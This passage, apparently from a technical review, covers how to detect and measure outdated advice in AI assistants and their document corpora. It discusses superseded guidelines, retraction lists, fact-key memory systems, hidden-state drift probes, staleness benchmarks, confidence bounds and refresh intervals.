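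*Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* (2026) reports that the two best of three models kept at least 90% of relevant studies in five review projects and cut screening by 62% to 97%. At 90%, a review with 20 relevant studies would lose two, which can be too many for detecting signals. Continuously updated reviews may be easier, because reviewers can refine the model's instructions on studies they have already classified. In *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* (2025), a model kept every study that one such review finally included and reduced the screening work for updates by about 80%.

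### Matching new trials to guidelines

Screening tools check whether a study fits a review's question, but a guideline panel also wants to know which studies could change its advice. *High-precision information retrieval for rapid clinical guideline updates* (Borchert, Wullenweber and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that links new trials to German cancer guidelines by disease and treatment, and compares its results with the randomized trials that experts had selected for two guideline updates. The table shows the effect of adding filters one after another, with the last row also excluding trials in children.

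| Filter | Esophageal cancer: precision | Esophageal cancer: recall | Hodgkin lymphoma: precision | Hodgkin lymphoma: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All randomized trials | 18% | 89% | 73% | 100% |
| Phase II or later | 29% | 77% | 71% | 80% |
| Phase III or later | 36% | 57% | 86% | 60% |
| Significant results only | 41% | 43% | 100% | 25% |

With the strictest filters, all ten trials the system found for Hodgkin lymphoma were relevant, but it missed 30 other relevant trials. Such filters may suit an early warning between full updates, because each false alarm takes an expert's time and a later exhaustive search can find the missed trials. A trial counted as relevant if the experts kept it for the update, whether or not it changed a recommendation. The system also found nine potentially relevant trials on esophageal cancer that were not in the experts' set, six of them because the original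 search had not named the drug.

Matching evidence to individual statements is less developed. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (Altammami, Ares-Rufo and colleagues, 2026) found 47 studies of automated guideline work published up to 2025, and only six dealt with finding evidence. In one of the six, searching by each statement's topic found the target evidence for 12 of 16 guideline statements, compared with five when searching without topics. However, the topic search covered a smaller share of the individual evidence items, 46% against 57%. No study had tested a complete automated process in a working guideline program.

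In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, Knauer, Greß and colleagues (2026) gave two models with web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini-high, the 2021 version of a German-language lymphoma guideline and asked them to predict its next update. They ran the test in August 2025, and the real update appeared that October with 30 substantive changes. With half credit for partial predictions, o4-mini-high scored 40% and Gemini 36.7%. The models did best on disease classification and treatment after relapse, and neither predicted any of the four changes to radiotherapy.

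OpenAI's model found three of the 26 publications that the update newly cited, and Gemini found one. OpenAI's model also invented 12 studies. Stronger models have since replaced both, so these scores probably understate what current systems can do. But the models also made errors of judgement. They often treated a modest or early result as a reason to change standard care, and they predicted that a newer drug combination would replace the older one in first-line treatment. The committee had seen the same trial results and listed the two as alternatives.

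## Finding superseded documents in a corpus

Update signals show when new evidence has made a review out of date. Often the publisher has already corrected, withdrawn or replaced a document, and whoever runs the assistant's corpus only has to find the stored copy. Some ways of finding these copies take almost no effort, while others require someone to compare old and new advice line by line.

### Comparing a copy with its source

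The easiest check is to download a page again and compare it with the stored copy. Software can turn each version into a hash, a short code that almost certainly changes if the text does, so even a large corpus is quick to compare. This catches revisions at the same address, but it also flags trivial edits, such as an added link, and misses a replacement at a new address if the old page is unchanged.

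A missing page can also be a sign that a document is out of date. AWMF, the umbrella body of Germany's medical societies, deletes guidelines from its site once they are no longer valid, according to *Implementation of study results in guidelines and adherence to guidelines*. When Martínez García, McFarlane and colleagues (2014) studied updated NICE guidelines in *Updated recommendations*, the original versions were no longer on the public site, so the researchers had to get them from NICE's internal files. Corpus managers who may later need to know when advice changed should therefore keep their own dated copies, outside the searchable index. However, a failed download doesn't prove that a page has gone. Ahmed and colleagues could automatically archive only 39 of the 87 official medical pages behind their benchmark.

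A copy can match its source exactly and still be stale. Copies of the Task Force's aspirin page were stale in this way between the 2018 trials and the 2022 revision, and only a search for new evidence could have detected the problem.

Comparing a copy with the original also fails when the publisher corrects the text only in a separate notice, as the EU does with its laws, because a copy with the error still matches the original. Internet standards are corrected the same way. Gracia gives the example of a standard that lists one network setting as number 51, when the correct number, 53, appears only in a separate list of errata.

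Corpus managers can find superseded documents by checking the publisher's notices. The EU's legal site links each act to a consolidated version that includes the corrections, and the publisher of Internet standards offers its errata in machine-readable form. But these notices don't reach copies on other sites. Gracia searched the web for 1,764 corrected errors in French and Italian versions of EU law and found at least 124 still in circulation, 113 of them outside EU websites.

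### Retraction lists

The Retraction Watch database lists papers that journals have retracted, and Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, now distributes it. Software can check a corpus against the database by title and year. Gracia checked 150 such matches and found that 145 were correct.

Language models can't replace a list of retracted papers. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. The models wrongly classified 82% to 88% of them as not retracted. They rarely made the opposite mistake, with 28 false alarms on 34,070 sound articles. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 retracted or otherwise doubtful papers, none of which mentioned the problems.

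A retraction list misses most stale documents, because publishers seldom retract advice that was sound when they issued it. It also misses papers that rely on retracted work. Of 397 retracted papers that Gracia traced, 212 had at least one citation dated a year or more after the retraction. Gracia had an AI model read 32 of these citations, and it could confirm 24. None of the 24 mentioned the retraction, and 15 relied on the retracted paper's results. To find such papers, a corpus manager has to check reference lists as well as titles.

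### Links from a new version to the old one

A version link records that one document replaces another. For example, the 2022 USPSTF statement says it updates the 2016 recommendation. Such links matter because a replacement may use different words from the original. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) describes an engineer who asks whether a security flaw in lodash, a popular software package, is still unpatched. The best match is the original warning, which says no fix exists. The release note announcing the fix ranks 420th of 2,300 documents.

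Bacellar's remedy first runs an ordinary similarity search, which finds the old document. It then looks up later documents about the same package, court question or drug, and passes on only those that have not been replaced. The table shows how often each method succeeded. Success required the right answer, and any replaced document had to come with a later one that supersedes it.

| Collection | Similarity search | With the second step |
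|---|---|---|
| Security advisories | 27.0% | 97.5% |
| US Supreme Court rulings | 17.2% | 92.6% |
| US drug approvals and recalls | 6.4% | 77.4% |

GPT-4o-mini wrongly reported a flaw as unpatched on 39% of questions after a similarity search and on 16% after the two-step search. Results were worst for the drug records because the drug's name led to several separate chains of documents on about 23% of questions. The method depends on identifiers that each lead to a single chain, and medical recommendations rarely have them.

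Users sometimes ask about an old version. In an example from *VersionRAG*, the question is about a setting in version 2.0 of the PyTorch library. Similarity search ranked the 2.0 page last of seven, because later versions describe the setting and 2.0 doesn't have it. Labelling each passage with its version and searching only passages from the right version raised accuracy by 21 to 47 percentage points. A plain filter on the labels worked about as well as a graph linking the versions (85.5% against 86.1%).

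Other questions are about the change itself, which may not be described in any document. For example, every page from a certain release onwards may describe a feature without recording when developers added it. Comparing consecutive versions in advance and storing the differences raised accuracy on such questions by a further 21 to 36 points.

Marking a whole guideline as superseded flags many recommendations that have not changed. Martínez García and colleagues compared nine updated NICE guidelines with their originals, which had 1,106 recommendations. The updates replaced 7.1% of these, made small amendments to 8.5% and deleted 11.2%, so only about 27% had changed. However, most of the others are not known to still be valid, because NICE had not reviewed the evidence for 70.8% of the original recommendations.

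Publishers often don't say which parts of a document changed. NICE recorded only 56% of the changes in those nine updates and explained 27%. Vernooij, Martínez García and colleagues (2017), in *Updated clinical guidelines experience major reporting limitations*, examined 60 guidelines updated in 2015 and found that only 16 clearly labelled each recommendation as new, modified or unchanged. Some documents don't mention earlier versions at all. *Do guidelines influence the implementation of health programs?* describes this problem in Ugandan districts, which held HIV guidelines from 2001, 2003 and 2006. Staff couldn't tell whether a newer one replaced the others or added to them.

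### Dates on single statements

Giving each statement its own validity interval avoids both problems, since a manager can end one recommendation and leave the ones around it in force. Large models also usually drop outdated advice when the prompt states its end date. The drawback is the work of matching each old statement to its successor.

Publishers supply only some of the information needed to find superseded documents. Under the standards quoted in *Guide to clinical practice guidelines*, a guideline should give its publication date, the date of its evidence review and a proposed date for its next review. The planned review date doesn't show when the advice will expire. If a statement's validity period has no end date, the statement may still be current, or nobody may have checked it.

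### Why similarity can't separate a contradiction from a repetition

Software could do this work by comparing each new statement with the stored ones and treating a close match as an update, but a close match may also be a repetition. Suppose an assistant has stored "the service runs on port 8000" and later receives "the service runs on port 8080". Only the number differs, so the two sentences have very similar vectors. A paraphrase of the original fact changes more of the sentence, so its vector can be further from the original than the update's is.

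Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, measured similarity in 98 pairs of statements. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, it averaged 0.812 for 22 contradictions and 0.800 for 32 repetitions. With so few pairs, this difference is too small to show that contradictions are always closer, but it shows that similarity hardly separates the two. A cut-off of 0.98 gave the best precision. Only 10 of the 15 pairs it marked as repetitions were repetitions, and it missed the other 22 repetitions.

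Similarity is therefore an unreliable way to find superseded documents, because a sentence with one changed number looks like a duplicate and a release note that cancels a warning looks unrelated to it. Adding a language model to judge the close matches didn't solve Yadav's problem, since the assistant still gave the old value in 25% to 60% of answers.

### Storing facts under a subject and relation

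Yadav's alternative, a system called MemStrata, splits each statement into a subject, a relation and an object. In the port example, the subject is "the port the service runs on", the relation is "is" and the object is "8000". The subject and relation together form a key. When a new statement arrives, the software looks for a current fact with the same key:

- If the object is the same, the statement is a repetition.
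- If the object differs, the software closes the old fact's validity interval, links it to the new one and leaves it out of later searches.
- If no fact has that key, the software stores the statement as new.

The system keeps the old fact, so it could in principle answer questions about the past. The comparison requires no similarity score or language model, although a model does the splitting.

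Yadav tested the method on 90 invented changes to software projects. For each change, an earlier and a later sentence differed in only one value. The table gives the share of correct answers when the model could decline to answer, and the share that gave the old value when it had to answer.

| What changed | Correct, ordinary RAG | Correct, MemStrata | Old value, ordinary RAG | Old value, MemStrata |
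|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions and other code details | 43% | 100% | 40% | 3% |
| Configuration settings | 25% | 100% | 35% | 0% |
| Package versions | 20% | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Programming interfaces | 40% | 95% | 35% | 0% |

When Yadav switched off the replacement rule and kept every statement, average accuracy fell from 99% to 33%. Ordinary RAG scored about the same, so the rule accounts for the gain.

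The method depends on extracting the same key from both sentences. MemStrata retired the old value in about 97% of cases when the sentences followed a template, but it could extract reliable keys in only about 44% of cases in free prose, where a sentence might contain several values. On that prose, it scored 62%, below the 74% of a system that had a language model re-rank ordinary search results. Yadav, who develops MemStrata, left this test out of the main results as a flawed measure of the replacement rule. However, a corpus of guidelines would probably look more like the free prose than the templated sentences.

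Superseded guidelines can be hard to detect because a new version may change which patients it covers as well as the advice. *USPSTF updates recommendations on aspirin and CVD* (2022) reports that in 2016 the Task Force advised offering aspirin to people aged 50 to 59 at raised risk, and in 2022 it made aspirin an individual decision for those aged 40 to 59. If the key used to match documents by subject includes the age range, the two versions get different keys and the 2016 advice is still treated as current.

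### The cost of recognizing the same fact

*StaleBench* measures how much this matching step matters. Its 892 facts come from Wikidata, a public database, and each changed at least once between 2010 and 2020. They include athletes' teams, politicians' offices and companies' owners. A memory system receives the statements in date order, then answers questions such as which team a cyclist rides for now. Wikidata's dates determine the right answer, and the reported results come from 468 facts not used for tuning.

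When every statement was kept, similarity search ranked an outdated one first for 53% of questions. Keeping only the latest statement about each fact works much better, provided the software recognizes when two statements concern the same fact. To make this matching harder, the test shortened names in later statements, for example from "Marcelo Ebrard" to "Ebrard". The table shows how often the current statement came first.

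| How the software recognizes a known fact | Full names | Short names | Points lost to imperfect matching, short names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a list of full names | 97.2% | 16.9% | 65.8 |
| Similarity above a threshold | 85.9% | 51.3% | 31.4 |
| Approximate spelling match with the list | 96.8% | 71.4% | 11.3 |
| Match with full names and all their short forms | 97.2% | 77.6% | 5.1 |
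| Perfect recognition | 97.9% | 82.7% | 0 |

The loss was 11.3 points when the list contained only the people and organizations in the questions, and it grew to 28.6 points when the list had 2,995 names. Using a language model, GLM-4.6, as the judge didn't help. It took 994 calls for 995 statements and put the current statement first for 45.9% of questions with short names. The four candidates shown to the model included the right stored fact 86% of the time, but the model often declined to make the match. The comparison is a little unfair to the model because it didn't have the list of names.

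Exact matching with full names also depends on the order in which statements reach the store. When an older statement arrived after the newest one for a quarter of the facts, the method's score fell from 97.2% to 72.9%, because the older statement overwrote the current value. Replacing a fact only when the incoming statement has a later date avoided this, but it depends on accurate dates. A corpus needs this rule because crawlers can easily find old documents late.

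### When retrieval scores rank the remedies wrongly

Ranking the current statement first isn't enough if the results also include the old one. *StaleBench* gave the top five results from each method to two models, Qwen2.5 14B and GLM-4.6, without showing dates.

| Method | Current statement first | Old and current both in top five | Qwen correct | GLM correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 46.4% | 97.4% | 55.8% | 61.1% |
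| Similarity search, then newest first | 92.5% | 97.4% | 32.9% | 67.7% |
| Look up the name, keep all versions | 98.9% | 99.8% | 32.7% | 68.4% |
| Look up the name, keep the latest version | 98.9% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 97.9% |

The two look-up methods returned the same first statement for all 468 questions, yet accuracy differed between them by 65.6 points for one model and 29.5 for the other. Only the lower-ranked results can explain these differences. Sorting the results by date doubled the share of questions with the current statement ranked first, but made Qwen's answers worse.

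Across 42 comparisons between methods, the share with the current statement first gave the wrong winner 13 times, and the share with old and current statements together did so twice. Some methods in the benchmark are only controls. In the 24 comparisons between methods that someone might deploy, the counts were three and zero. A search that finds neither version scores perfectly on the second measure, so that measure needs to be reported with the first.

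Showing each statement's year nearly closed the gap. Qwen then scored 98.3% with either look-up method, and GLM scored 95.7% and 97.2%. Dates help here because the model is given both versions and the newer one is always right. They help much less when the only document is old, as in Ahmed's tests.

Correctly flagging a superseded fact is also useless if the search ignores the flag. *StaleBench* tested Graphiti, a memory system, on 150 facts. Graphiti flagged most superseded facts as invalid, but its default search returned them anyway. The search ranked the current fact first for 34.7% of questions by default, and for 83.3% when it took the flags into account.

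### Tracing one replaced recommendation

NICE's guideline on type 2 diabetes in adults shows how the checks work together. Suppose a corpus contains a copy from early 2022. The 2015 version started drug treatment with metformin alone, and the 2026 version starts most people on metformin plus an SGLT-2 inhibitor, according to TM Magazine.

Comparing that copy with the live page would have triggered an alert within months, for reasons unrelated to the first-line treatment. NICE's *Update information* lists a link added in May 2022 and a recommendation about younger adults added that August. A manager who refreshed the copy each time would still have had the old first-line advice, which was correct at the time.

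By 5 September 2025, *Guideline in a nutshell* (Galloway, 2025) had described a draft that introduced the two-drug treatment. The live guideline kept the old advice for at least another 166 days. During that time, a fresh copy matched its source, and only someone following NICE's drafts could have added a warning. A search for update signals might have flagged the change even earlier, because it is based on research showing that SGLT-2 inhibitors protect the heart and kidneys.

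NICE published the change on 18 February 2026 (*NICE widens access to SGLT-2 inhibitors and GLP-1s in updated type 2*, The Pharmaceutical Journal, 2026). The next comparison after that date would catch it, but the version link would not. NICE lists the documents that the guideline replaces, including guidelines from 2008 and 2009, but not the guideline's own earlier text, which it revised under the same number. Checking the link would therefore flag a leftover 2009 guideline but miss an outdated 2025 copy of the current guideline. Checking a retraction list would not flag either document.

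From 18 February, a manager could also end the old recommendation's validity interval. A fact key might not do this automatically, because NICE now gives separate recommendations for people with and without other relevant conditions, and a key for "adults with type 2 diabetes" may match neither. A hospital protocol in the same corpus that copied the 2015 advice is harder to find, because its page hasn't changed and NICE's notices don't mention it. Someone would have to compare its text with the new recommendation.

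## Detecting outdated answers from the model

Checking the corpus can't catch old advice that comes from the model's weights, so someone has to check the answers too. Developers often have the assistant search the web or warn the user when the model's confidence seems low. This catches some guesses, but it can miss outdated advice, because a model can have high confidence in answers that were once correct.

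### Why a confident answer can be out of date

Semantic entropy is a common measure of doubt. Software asks a model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning and calculates:

H = −Σ p_c ln p_c

Here p_c is the share of answers in group c. If five answers split three to two, H is 0.67. If all five agree, H is 0 and the method rates the answer as reliable. But *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out that the model may have given the same wrong answer five times. This can easily happen with outdated advice, such as the Task Force's 2016 aspirin advice, because the training data may repeat it in thousands of places.

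Researchers often evaluate such methods with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a detector of wrong answers, this is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Semantic entropy reached only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, according to *The Confidence Manifold* (2026).

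A model's explanation can also make old advice more convincing. The European Association of Urology's 2024 guideline suggested considering the cancer drug sacituzumab govitecan. Its 2025 guideline dropped the drug after it lost its US approval for urothelial cancer, which usually starts in the bladder. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that models may support outdated recommendations like this one with evidence that was valid under the earlier standard, which makes the outdated advice harder to detect.

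Asking a model how sure it is has not solved the problem of detecting outdated answers. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) excludes claims whose truth changes over time, so its results don't show whether stated confidence drops when a fact goes out of date.

### A classifier that reads the model's hidden states

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, looked for a separate signal inside the model. They used Wikidata to build dated histories of heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organizations and company owners, then wrote 3,511 questions about 1,342 of these facts. A fact counts as "drifted" for a model if the correct answer changed between the model's training cutoff and April 2026. For example, Pennsylvania's governor changed in January 2023, so that fact has drifted for Llama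 2 (cutoff September 2022) but not for Qwen2.5 (cutoff June 2024).

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the hidden state. The researchers recorded the hidden state h at the start of each answer and trained a linear classifier, or probe, on it:

score = σ(w·h + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and the function σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The researchers trained each probe on 80% of the facts and tested it on the rest. They kept all questions about the same fact on one side of the split, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorizing facts.

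Across six models, the probe detected drift with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.93. Methods based on confidence, consistency or correctness averaged 0.49 to 0.56, which is close to guessing. The comparison favors the probe, the only one of these methods trained on drift labels, but it still shows that confidence, consistency and correctness are poor signals of which facts have changed.

The year in a question could have indicated whether the answer was outdated, since a question about 2025 is more likely to involve a changed fact than one about 2015. When the researchers included all years, AUROC was 0.94 to 0.98. They therefore based their main results only on questions about years after each model's cutoff. Even after the cutoff, later years leave more time for facts to change, so they also tested prompts without the date words, and average AUROC fell only from 0.919 to 0.881.

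To see whether the probe works on unfamiliar kinds of fact, the researchers expanded the data to 18 relations, such as sports and company roles. They trained the probe on 17 relations and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each relation. The average AUROC was 0.821, compared with 0.882 when the training data included every relation. A probe trained on only the original four relations had an AUROC of 0.785 on the 14 new ones.

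A model has no information about events after its training data ends, so the probe is probably detecting signs that a fact was likely to change. The probe worked best on facts that often appear alongside dates in Dolma, a public collection of training text. AUROC was 0.945 for the quarter of facts with the most such mentions and 0.782 for the quarter with the fewest.

A simpler way to predict change is to use a fact's history. The researchers compared the probe with a constant-hazard baseline:

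s = 1 − e^(−ρt)

Here ρ is the number of changes per year before the cutoff, and t is the time since the cutoff. If a club changed coaches every two years on average, ρ is 0.5 and the estimated chance of a change within two years is 63%. For a company that changed owners once in 20 years, the estimate is about 10%. This baseline reached an AUROC of 0.709 on facts that had changed before, against 0.905 for the probe on the same questions. A baseline that also used the current coach's or owner's tenure might have come closer to the probe.

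The researchers then simulated an assistant that could check only 20% of its answers against an outside source. The table shows how many of the stale facts each method would have caught.

| How the assistant chooses which answers to check | Stale facts caught |
|---|---|
| Drift probe | 63% |
| How often the fact changed in the past | 49% |
| Entropy of the answer's first token | 45% |
| Probe trained to detect correct answers | 29% |
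| Semantic entropy | 24% |
| Random choice | 20% |

Token entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words. Its 45% is high for a method with an AUROC of about 0.53, so the two tests may have used different mixes of questions. The simulation also replaced every checked answer with the correct one, which a real search would not always find.

The probe's advantage nearly disappeared for facts with no recorded change before the cutoff, where it caught 48% of stale facts, compared with 44% for token entropy. This matters in medicine, where a recommendation may be changing for the first time.

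The six models have at most 9 billion parameters each and are much weaker than current leading models. The facts have short, definite answers, such as a name, whereas a medical recommendation may depend on age, dose and other conditions. The researchers list medical guidelines among the subjects still to test. Their method also needs labelled examples and access to the model's hidden states, which companies that sell models online don't normally provide, so a model's developer could use it but a hospital that buys an assistant usually could not. The probe is meant to detect changed facts in the model's own knowledge, so it doesn't directly check whether a retrieved document is outdated.

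### Writing questions from old and new guidelines

Anyone with access to an assistant can test it with questions whose answers have changed. Vladika and colleagues introduced the first set of such questions for medicine, and later sets use successive guidelines. The main difficulty is finding genuine changes, because a newer document on the same topic may be a summary or come from a different organization, and new wording may not change the advice.

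Zeng and colleagues built ChronoEvo from 3,411 chains of related guidelines from Guan and colleagues. They used GPT-5 to identify documents that directly revised an earlier one. This gave them 1,266 pairs, but they had the full text of both versions for only 379. GPT-5 then extracted 1,849 possible changes in advice.

In a separate step, GPT-5 checked each change against both texts. It had to confirm that the old guideline supported the old statement, that the new guideline supported the new one, that both concerned the same clinical question, and that the difference was real and mattered for patient care. This left 1,709 changes. Zeng and colleagues did not have a clinician check every pair, but a hospital that needs only a few hundred questions could.

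The correct answer to each question should differ between the two versions, as in the hepatitis B cases that Siepmann and colleagues wrote. For the urology example, a tester could describe a patient who would have qualified for sacituzumab govitecan under the 2024 guideline and ask which treatments to consider. A direct question about whether to give the drug is easier to write, but it may encourage the model to agree, as GPT-4o often did in Wu and colleagues' tests.

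Guan and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, which are easy to score. They asked each question in three versions with the options in different orders, because a model may favor a particular position. But users don't normally supply a list of options, so open questions are a better test of a deployed assistant.

The set should also include recommendations that stayed the same between versions. Otherwise, an assistant that treats all older advice as outdated could score well, as Llama 3.1 8B would have in Ahmed's labelling test.

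### Scoring old advice separately from other errors

A single accuracy score combines outdated answers with other mistakes. To separate them, a tester can sort answers into five groups: current, outdated, a mixture of old and new, wrong for another reason, and no answer. The share of outdated answers means little without the other shares, because an assistant that refuses every question gives no outdated answers.

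In Guan and colleagues' results, GPT-4o chose the outdated option only 7.6% of the time, half as often as GPT-5. But it also chose "I don't know" 36.7% of the time, and it chose the current option only 45.0% of the time, compared with 70.7% for GPT-5. Among answers that picked either the old or the new advice, the outdated share was 14% for GPT-4o and 18% for GPT-5.

*ChurnBench* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026) separates errors caused by outdated data from errors in reasoning. It simulates a company's software licences and logs every change. It then compares each wrong answer with the log as it stood when the assistant's data was last refreshed and when the user asked. An answer that was correct at the last refresh counts as a freshness error, and one that was wrong at both times counts as a reasoning error.

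Someone testing an assistant on a guideline could compare its wrong answers with every earlier edition. If an answer matches the edition in the assistant's index, a stale copy is the likely cause. If it matches an edition that the index doesn't contain, the old advice more likely came from the model's weights or another document.

Language models can grade open answers, but they make mistakes. On 300 answers, GPT-5 agreed with the surgeons' final judgements 99.0% of the time on whether an answer recognized a change, 89.7% on whether it was clinically correct, and 85.3% on whether it applied the change fully. Errors of this size matter when stale answers are rare. If one answer in 100 is stale and the grader wrongly flags 2% of the rest, about two of every three flags will be false. A clinician should therefore read every answer flagged as outdated, plus a random sample of the others to check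 for stale answers the grader missed.

### Testing the assistant with and without retrieval

The tester should run the questions on the complete assistant, with its usual search, index and instructions, because changing any of these can change the result. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 performed substantially worse with outside search tools than with its built-in search. It answered 70.1% of the questions correctly with its built-in search and 48.6% without any search.

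To find the source of an error, the tester can put each question to the model alone, to the complete assistant, and to the model with the current document supplied. The table shows how to interpret the most useful combinations of answers.

| Model alone | Complete assistant | Model given the current document | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated | Current | Current | Retrieval corrected the model's old knowledge |
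| Current | Outdated | Current | The search returned outdated text |
| Outdated | Outdated | Current | The search missed the current document, or other results outweighed it |
| Outdated | Outdated | Outdated | The model kept its old advice or misread the document |

Differences between answers are only a reason to check the search results, since answers also vary by chance. Each run should begin in a new chat so that one answer can't influence the next. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* compares models with and without access to a German guideline on mouth cancer. Its automated judge was not told which answers came from a model with access, which kept it from favoring either group.

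Hu and colleagues gave the model the right documents, first alone and then with the other search results. If the model succeeded in the first case and failed in the second, the extra results had misled it. Such misleading results were the main cause of failure for the two best systems they tested, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The automatic diagnoses agreed closely with human checks (kappa = 0.93).

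### How many questions are enough

Suppose an assistant gives no stale answers to 300 questions. Its true rate may still be above zero, because the questions could have missed its errors. If the true rate is p and the questions are independent, the chance of seeing no stale answers in n questions is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 questions, p is 0.0099, or about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of questions gives nearly the same result. The exact method also works when there are some failures, and *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses it to limit the error rate of automated judges.

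| Questions | Stale answers | 95% upper bound on the stale rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.3% |

The usual formula for a margin of error estimates the standard error as √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed rate and n is the sample size, so it wrongly gives a margin of zero when a test finds no errors. *Position* (2025) argues against using such formulas on small tests of language models and shows that they also give misleading intervals when questions come in related groups.

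Guideline questions usually come in groups. ChronoEvo's 1,709 changes come from only 308 guideline revisions, and an assistant whose index lacks a revision may get every question about that revision wrong. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of questions per group and r is the correlation between answers in a group. With 30 guidelines, ten questions on each and a correlation of 0.3, 300 questions count as only about 81 independent ones. The upper bound on the error rate after a perfect result is then about 3.6%, not 1%. Asking the same question three times shows how much the answers vary, but it doesn't triple the sample.

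The bound applies only to questions like those in the test. If testers instead took 300 random user questions and only 30 had answers that had changed, a perfect score would give an upper bound of 9.5% on the stale rate for changed answers. Testing only changed recommendations gives a much tighter bound, but the result can't serve as the error rate for everyday use.

### Keeping the test itself up to date

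The answers in a test set can go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined questions whose answers can change in five widely used test sets published between 2017 and 2023. By July 2025, 24% to 64% of the official answers to these questions no longer matched what the researchers found online. One set still gave China as the most populous country after India had overtaken it. The researchers' lookup was right only about 90% of the time, so some of these mismatches are lookup errors.

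Up-to-date models lose credit on questions with outdated answer keys. GPT-4o mini lost credit for a current answer on 17% to 24% of these questions, depending on the set. Of the errors Hu and colleagues found in reference answers, 86% arose because the answer or the page that had supported it had changed.

If publishers revised recommendations as fast as the Spanish ones expired in their first year, 24 answer keys in a 300-question staleness test (8%) would be wrong within a year. That is far too many for a test meant to detect a 1% stale rate. Each question therefore needs a link to its source guideline and the date its answer was last checked, so that a revision prompts someone to update the answer.

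A fixed question set also becomes easier as newer models train on text that contains its answers. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro, without web access, correctly answered 74.3% of questions in FreshQA, a well-known set about changing facts, but only 20.5% of newly written news questions. Differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. *LiveClin* (2026) describes a similar pattern in medicine, where models score higher on older cases because they have been exposed to them and lower on newer cases because they lack the knowledge.

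Test makers have different ways of dealing with outdated answer keys and with models learning the questions. FreshQA has about 600 questions, and people update the answers, according to *OKBench* (2025). This corrects old keys but doesn't prevent models from learning the questions. LiveBench replaces about a sixth of its questions each month, so the whole set is replaced in about six months, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on claims of state-of-the-art performance. *LiveMedBench* (2026) adds clinical cases from online medical communities every week. It found that models did worse on cases from after their cutoffs and that retrieval recovered much of the loss.

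Some question sets are generated automatically. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) compares successive copies of Wikidata and writes questions about the differences. The same approach could work for guidelines, because each revision supplies an old statement and a new one. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) plans a yearly update that removes questions most leading models can answer without the web and adds questions based on newer information.

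A staleness test should keep some questions that the model can answer correctly without documents, because they can show when an outdated document overrides a correct answer. Reusing some questions in the next edition, after rechecking their answers, also helps. If every question changes, a lower score could mean that the assistant has become more outdated or that the new questions are harder.

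## How often to update

The refresh interval, the time between two updates, is one of the few things an operator can change to reduce the number of outdated answers an assistant gives. A team could refresh everything on a fixed schedule, refresh a document when a signal suggests it has changed, check a document when a question needs it, or wait for a retrained model. The choice depends mostly on how fast the content changes.

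### The average stale share

Suppose documents go out of date at a constant rate of λ a year and someone refreshes the whole collection every T years. Every copy is current just after a refresh. A time t later, the probability that a given copy is stale is 1 − e^(−λt). The average of this from 0 to T is the share of the collection that is stale at a typical moment:

stale share = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

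Cho and Garcia-Molina derived the equivalent expression for search engines in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*. When λT is small, the stale share is close to λT/2, so halving the interval T roughly halves the stale share.

The 5.5-year median for reviews gives λ = 0.693/5.5, or about 0.126 a year. With yearly updates, the stale share is 1 − 0.1184/0.126, or about 6%. The table applies the formula to other lifetimes from earlier sections.

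| Content | Median life | Two-yearly | Yearly | Monthly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic reviews | 5.5 years | 12% | 6% | 0.5% |
| Cardiovascular reviews | 2.9 years | 20% | 11% | 1.0% |
| COVID-19 recommendations | 739 days | 28% | 15% | 1.4% |
| COVID-19 drug recommendations | 335 days | 48% | 30% | 3.1% |

As a rule of thumb, refreshing at intervals of about one-seventh of the median life keeps the stale share near 5%. That means roughly every ten months for reviews and every 50 days for the drug recommendations.

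The intervals also need to be regular, because long gaps add more staleness than short ones remove. If refreshes come at random times but still average one a year, Cho and Garcia-Molina's formulas give a stale share of λT/(1 + λT), which is 11% for reviews instead of 6%.

### How well a constant rate fits

If reviews went out of date at a constant rate, 12% would be out of date after one year and 22% after two. Shojania and colleagues observed 15% and 23%, and with only 100 reviews the differences could easily be due to chance. But the constant-rate formula treats every new edition as current, while 7% of those reviews already had an update signal at publication.

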